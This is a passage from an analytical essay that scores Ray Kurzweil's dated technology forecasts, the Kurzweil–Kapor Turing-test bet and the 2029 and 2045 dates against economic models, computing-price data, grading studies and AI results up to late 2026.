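The two camps have some members in common. Anton Korinek, a co-author of the paper on innovation networks, also worked with Charles Jones and other colleagues on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), published in September by the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute. The report presents scenarios for how AI could affect the American economy by 2030 if it automates cognitive work but does not bring rapid advances in robotics. It does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

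| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent a year. The labour share drops 15 percentage points, to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent. Compared with a world without AI, pay is 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs but 34 percent higher in all other jobs, because the tasks in those other jobs have become the scarce ones. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use came close to the substantial scenario.

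Almost none of this growth comes from faster research. Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, partly because physical tasks still hold research back and partly because ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising, but say their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model can't produce a singularity under any assumptions, so its small research effect isn't evidence against one. Its growth can still reach 15 percent a year, half the rate usually called explosive, without any runaway in research, so GDP growth that fast wouldn't by itself show that Kurzweil's loop has begun.

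### What would tell the two models apart

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it will arrive. More impressive AI might therefore not settle the argument. Useful evidence has to show how capable machines combine with the rest of the economy.

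In the software data, coding rose 180 percent and releases rose 30 percent. These figures fit a weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5 if coding is 36 percent of the work, but they fit the formula without bottlenecks equally well if coding is 25 percent. Data can distinguish the two formulas only as coding gets much cheaper.

| Coding activity, compared with before AI | Releases with weak links | Releases without bottlenecks |
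|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.6 times | 5.8 times |

If programmers' tools improve another tenfold or more and the number of software releases barely changes, Jones's model fits better. If releases keep increasing, either tasks can substitute for one another more easily than he thinks or machines have begun to do the rest of the job. A survey of how programmers spend their time could distinguish between these two explanations.

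The AI labs could run a similar test on themselves. Davidson and colleagues' model implies that capability should rise faster and faster once automation passes the threshold, even if the lab's staff and computing power grow no faster than before. An index like Google DeepMind's would show this, provided the lab also published how much computing power it used, so that outsiders could tell whether the acceleration came from a feedback loop or a bigger budget.

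Spending is another clue, because when tasks are strong complements, spending shifts towards those that remain slow. Jones shows that information technology's share of American GDP has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, even though the technology has improved enormously. A large and lasting rise in that share, paid for by customers rather than investors, would be evidence against his argument. So would robots that can rewire an old building or look after a confused patient at night, two of the jobs that he and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades.

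## How Kurzweil's forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and many can now be checked. He was often right about what software would do, but too optimistic about the price of computing and far too optimistic about virtual reality and new materials. His best-known prediction is that machines will reach human level by 2029. That date once seemed much too early, but many forecasters now expect human-level machines even sooner.

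### The computing curve and his own data

The formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005 and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ in 2023, an increase of about 220,000 times. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, adjusted for inflation. The actual gain was about a twentieth of the predicted one. If computing was on the curve in 2005, by 2023 it had reached only the level that the curve gives for 2019.

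Computing still improved rapidly, doubling about every 1.3 years. But the curve also implied that the doublings would keep getting faster, and the 2024 book's figures allow a rough test of this. The book puts the gain since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion-fold, and dividing that by the 11,200-fold gain since 2005 gives the gain up to 2005.

| Period | Average doubling time on the 2001 curve | Average doubling time in the 2024 figures |
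|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2005 | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2005 to 2023 | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |

The 2024 figures show a slight acceleration, but this may reflect a change in what counts as a calculation. The 2001 projections included a gain of at least a hundredfold from switching to neural-net arithmetic in 2000, but chips designed for neural nets became common only in the 2010s. If the switch supplied only a tenfold gain after 2005, the doubling time for arithmetic of the same kind was about 1.8 years, and the acceleration disappears. If it supplied the full hundredfold, the doubling time was about 2.6 years.

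The slower figure is close to what Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). They compared graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 on the same kind of arithmetic and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it rises only about 160-fold in eighteen years. Their method leaves out the gains from moving work off ordinary processors and from using less precise numbers, both of which made AI cheaper. Kurzweil's larger figure therefore fairly describes what buyers gained, but some of those gains can happen only once.

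Kurzweil himself now draws the trend in computing per dollar as a straight line, without the extra acceleration. AI companies have made up for the slower improvement by buying far more computers, which his chart does not measure.

### Dated claims from 2001

The 2001 essay also makes predictions that depend on more than the price of computing.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Two or three years late |
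| Glasses project images into the wearer's eyes | 2010 | Google sold an early version to testers in 2013; still far less common than phones |
| Moore's law ends | 2019 at the latest | Slowed, but engineers were still shrinking transistors |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2010s | On time or a few years late |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of a human brain | About 2023 | Depends on the estimate of the brain |
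| Robots the size of blood cells scan living brains | 2030 | Not due yet; nothing close exists |

The claim about the $1,000 brain is the hardest to score. The PDP-1, a 1959 computer, carried out about 100,000 operations per second and cost about $120,000, or roughly $1.25 million in 2023 dollars. Multiplying its price-performance by 1.6 trillion gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023. That is about 1/150 of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain, but slightly above his 2024 estimate of 10¹⁴. Nobody knows the right figure, so it may have been fair to lower it, but an estimate that can change this much is a poor test of the forecast.

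The prediction about reading was much more accurate. By the end of the 2010s, programs could answer questions about short passages they had never seen, and by 2023 they could summarise and discuss whole documents. The prediction was ambitious because translation and speech software in 2001 gave little reason to expect it.

A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a volunteer assessment of the forecasts, noticed the same pattern in the predictions for 2019 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had expected chips made from carbon nanotubes, but in 2020 these were not expected any time soon. Several software predictions, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true within the previous few years. The reader thought Kurzweil generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software.

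One would expect the opposite pattern from his method, since his data on hardware were much better than his reasons for predicting when the software would arrive. One explanation is that software spreads as soon as someone writes it, whereas a new material also needs factories, and new glasses need people who want to wear them.

### Why the scores range from 86 percent to 24 percent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 127 of them correct. The 86 percent quoted by Metatrends comes from this count.

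Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine people took part, one of whom rated every prediction. Another group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions separately.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) used the same five-point scale and gave each volunteer 105 predictions in random order. This time 34 volunteers supplied 3,078 ratings.

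| Graders | Year predicted | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% "wrong", 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Some of the gap for 2009 comes from Kurzweil's leniency about dates. His 127 successes include 12 that he called "essentially correct", meaning he thought they would come true within a few years. Without them, the score he gave himself falls to 78 percent, still far above the score anyone else gave him.

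The wording of the predictions matters more, because Kurzweil often predicts that a technology will be in use without specifying how widely. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that he seemed to call a thing "common" if people could buy it, whatever it cost and however few did. If a dozen hospitals use a device, a lenient grader can count the prediction that it is "in use" as true, while a strict one counts it as false.

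The score also depends on how the grader divides the text. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cars would use "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, while most local roads would stay conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the ambitious half false and the easy half true. As a single prediction, it would have been false. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score, because his mistaken belief that virtual reality would be everywhere counts as separate errors about phone calls, medical examinations and sex. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five of the predictions for 2019, and they rated all five false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality or simulated touch.

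Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of coming true. On average, a grader who scores the parts separately gives Kurzweil 70 percent, while one who requires all three to be right gives him 34 percent. Neither grader is wrong, so quoting any of these scores without the method behind it is misleading.

The volunteers' scores are more credible than Kurzweil's, because the volunteers had less at stake and two separate groups both put him below 50 percent. But the volunteers came largely from an online community interested in AI and rationality, and some may have missed technologies that existed but weren't widely known. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems about right, although nobody has calculated what score chance would produce or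 graded other forecasters of 1999 the same way.

The lower score for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil is less accurate the further ahead he looks, perhaps because he expects everything to happen too soon. If he is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 would come true by 2029, but if he expects change at twice its real speed, they would take until 2039. Neither rule would fit every case. He predicted that most meetings and lessons would take place remotely in 2019. They did not, but for a time in 2020 they did, because of a pandemic he had not foreseen.

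### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The bet has written rules, and under Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. Three judges each interview one machine and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The people may not use computers or implants to help them think, and the judges must not know them. Everyone may lie about their life history. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

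- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four participants from least to most human, and the machine's median rank at least equals that of two of the three people.

If the judges couldn't tell the participants apart and ranked them at random, the machine would still fail the ranking condition 44 percent of the time, because it has to seem at least as human as two real people. The rules require at least three such trials but do not specify how many the machine must pass. On the ranking alone, a machine indistinguishable from a person would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only an 18 percent chance of passing all three. A committee of three has to work out the details. Its members are Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, and a neutral third person they choose together.

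In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from experience, but a computer has no body, senses or feelings. He thought most of what people know about being alive is tacit, so nobody has written it down. Even a machine that had read a whole library would therefore fail to pass as human when a clever judge asked about such things.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and could watch an enormous amount of human interaction online. He also noted that the machine would have to invent a human past and keep it consistent, which most people would find difficult. It would therefore need more than ordinary human intelligence to pass the Turing test.

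Kapor's argument is much weaker now that language models can talk convincingly about hunger, grief and the smell of rain. They learned to do this mostly from text, because people have written a great deal about these experiences. The Turing test also measures only what a judge can ask and a participant can answer in writing, so knowledge that cannot be put into words is hard to test, even though it matters a lot to a cook or a nurse.

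Machines have already passed much easier tests. In five-minute chats in 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the chatbot, was unimpressed, and did not use it to claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims like this one.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a better-designed study in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then picked the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a human character, as the person 73 percent of the time. A trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* pointed out that judges who can't tell the difference should be right about half the time. A score of 73 percent means that the judges could tell the two apart but had the wrong idea of what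 a person sounds like. Judges who knew this could reverse their choices and be right 73 percent of the time, so the same program might do badly against the expert judges that Kurzweil and Kapor could appoint.

The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about it, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. AI has improved a lot since then. The main obstacle may now be that companies train their models to admit that they are machines, but the rules let Kurzweil supply the machine, and he or anyone else could retrain a downloadable model to imitate a person.

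### The 2029 date and the AI of late 2026

Winning the bet might no longer settle whether machines have reached human level. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil has also raised his own standard. In a podcast from early 2026, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas from them. He said a machine that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person.

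Machines most clearly meet the higher standard in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

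Some sceptics named in advance abilities they doubted machines would have by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described a bet they had offered Elon Musk, with a pool that supporters raised to $500,000. One test was to convert proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reported that dozens of AI agents, working under its staff, had done this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Another test was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no machine can do yet.

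AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. It reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where an agent has to work out the goal for itself. The score rose to 99.9 percent when the software around the model preserved its reasoning between steps. Much of Astra's weakness in the standard set-up therefore came from losing track of what it had worked out, which engineers can fix more easily than an inability to reason.

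Judgement about research is a more serious weakness. Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* (August 2026) by having models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Progress in mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, evidently doesn't guarantee progress in work that requires expert judgement.

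Machines are close to or past the level of an ordinary person at a keyboard. They excel in some fields and fall short in others when judged by Kurzweil's new standard. AI is improving quickly enough that 2029, three years away, looks like a reasonable date for machines to reach human level in most intellectual work, but it looks much too early for them to cook in a stranger's kitchen.

### What other forecasters expect

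The consensus forecast for human-level machines moved to Kurzweil's date of 2029, while his own forecast hardly changed. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast was about 2060. The consensus on Metaculus was in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting his 2024 book, matched his 2029 date by May 2022, and at one point fell to 2026.

The most striking recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65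 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Such estimates are uncertain, as the mixed reports from the labs suggest, and the forecast could shift back, since it moved this far in only a few months.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts with two others. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) gave a much later median date of 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

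Lee's complaint that nobody could score Benaich's prediction is fair. Benaich judged two of his ten predictions from the year before right, five partly right and three wrong, but the grader can choose the result when a prediction has no definition. The panel's forecast is the easiest to check but probably the most out of date, because its members answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results.

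The record of recent AI forecasts gives a more general reason to doubt the late dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd had also underestimated progress, predicting that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

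Todd's results are stronger evidence against the panel's 2050 date than against Kurzweil's 2029 date. But revenue and test scores are easier to measure than general ability, and people who underestimated both could still be right that the last human skills will take a long time to automate. Eighteen months is also a short period, and one surprise can make many forecasts wrong.

### Why success in 2029 would say little about 2045

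If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have made one of the best long-range forecasts in the history of technology. That would lend only limited support to his 2045 date, because the merger of humans and AI he predicts for that year depends on devices inside the body, and his predictions about hardware and biology have been wrong most often.

Kurzweil's record on tiny robots is already poor. In *Bet 1*, he called it "a conservative expectation" that scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, which meant between 2022 and 2027. He has since predicted that nanotechnology will mature in the 2030s.

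Existing links between brains and computers are also far from what he describes. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but these use a few thousand electrodes at most, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. The number of electrodes would have to double every year and a half, starting from 3,000, to reach even one neuron in a thousand by 2045. In *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

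Kurzweil's best answer is that past trends won't apply, because superhuman AI will design the brain implants. That makes his 2029 forecast relevant to his 2045 one after all, and AI might well find a better way to reach neurons than adding electrodes. But surgeons would still have to test a new implant in people and monitor them for years to check that it was safe, and healthy people would have to want one.
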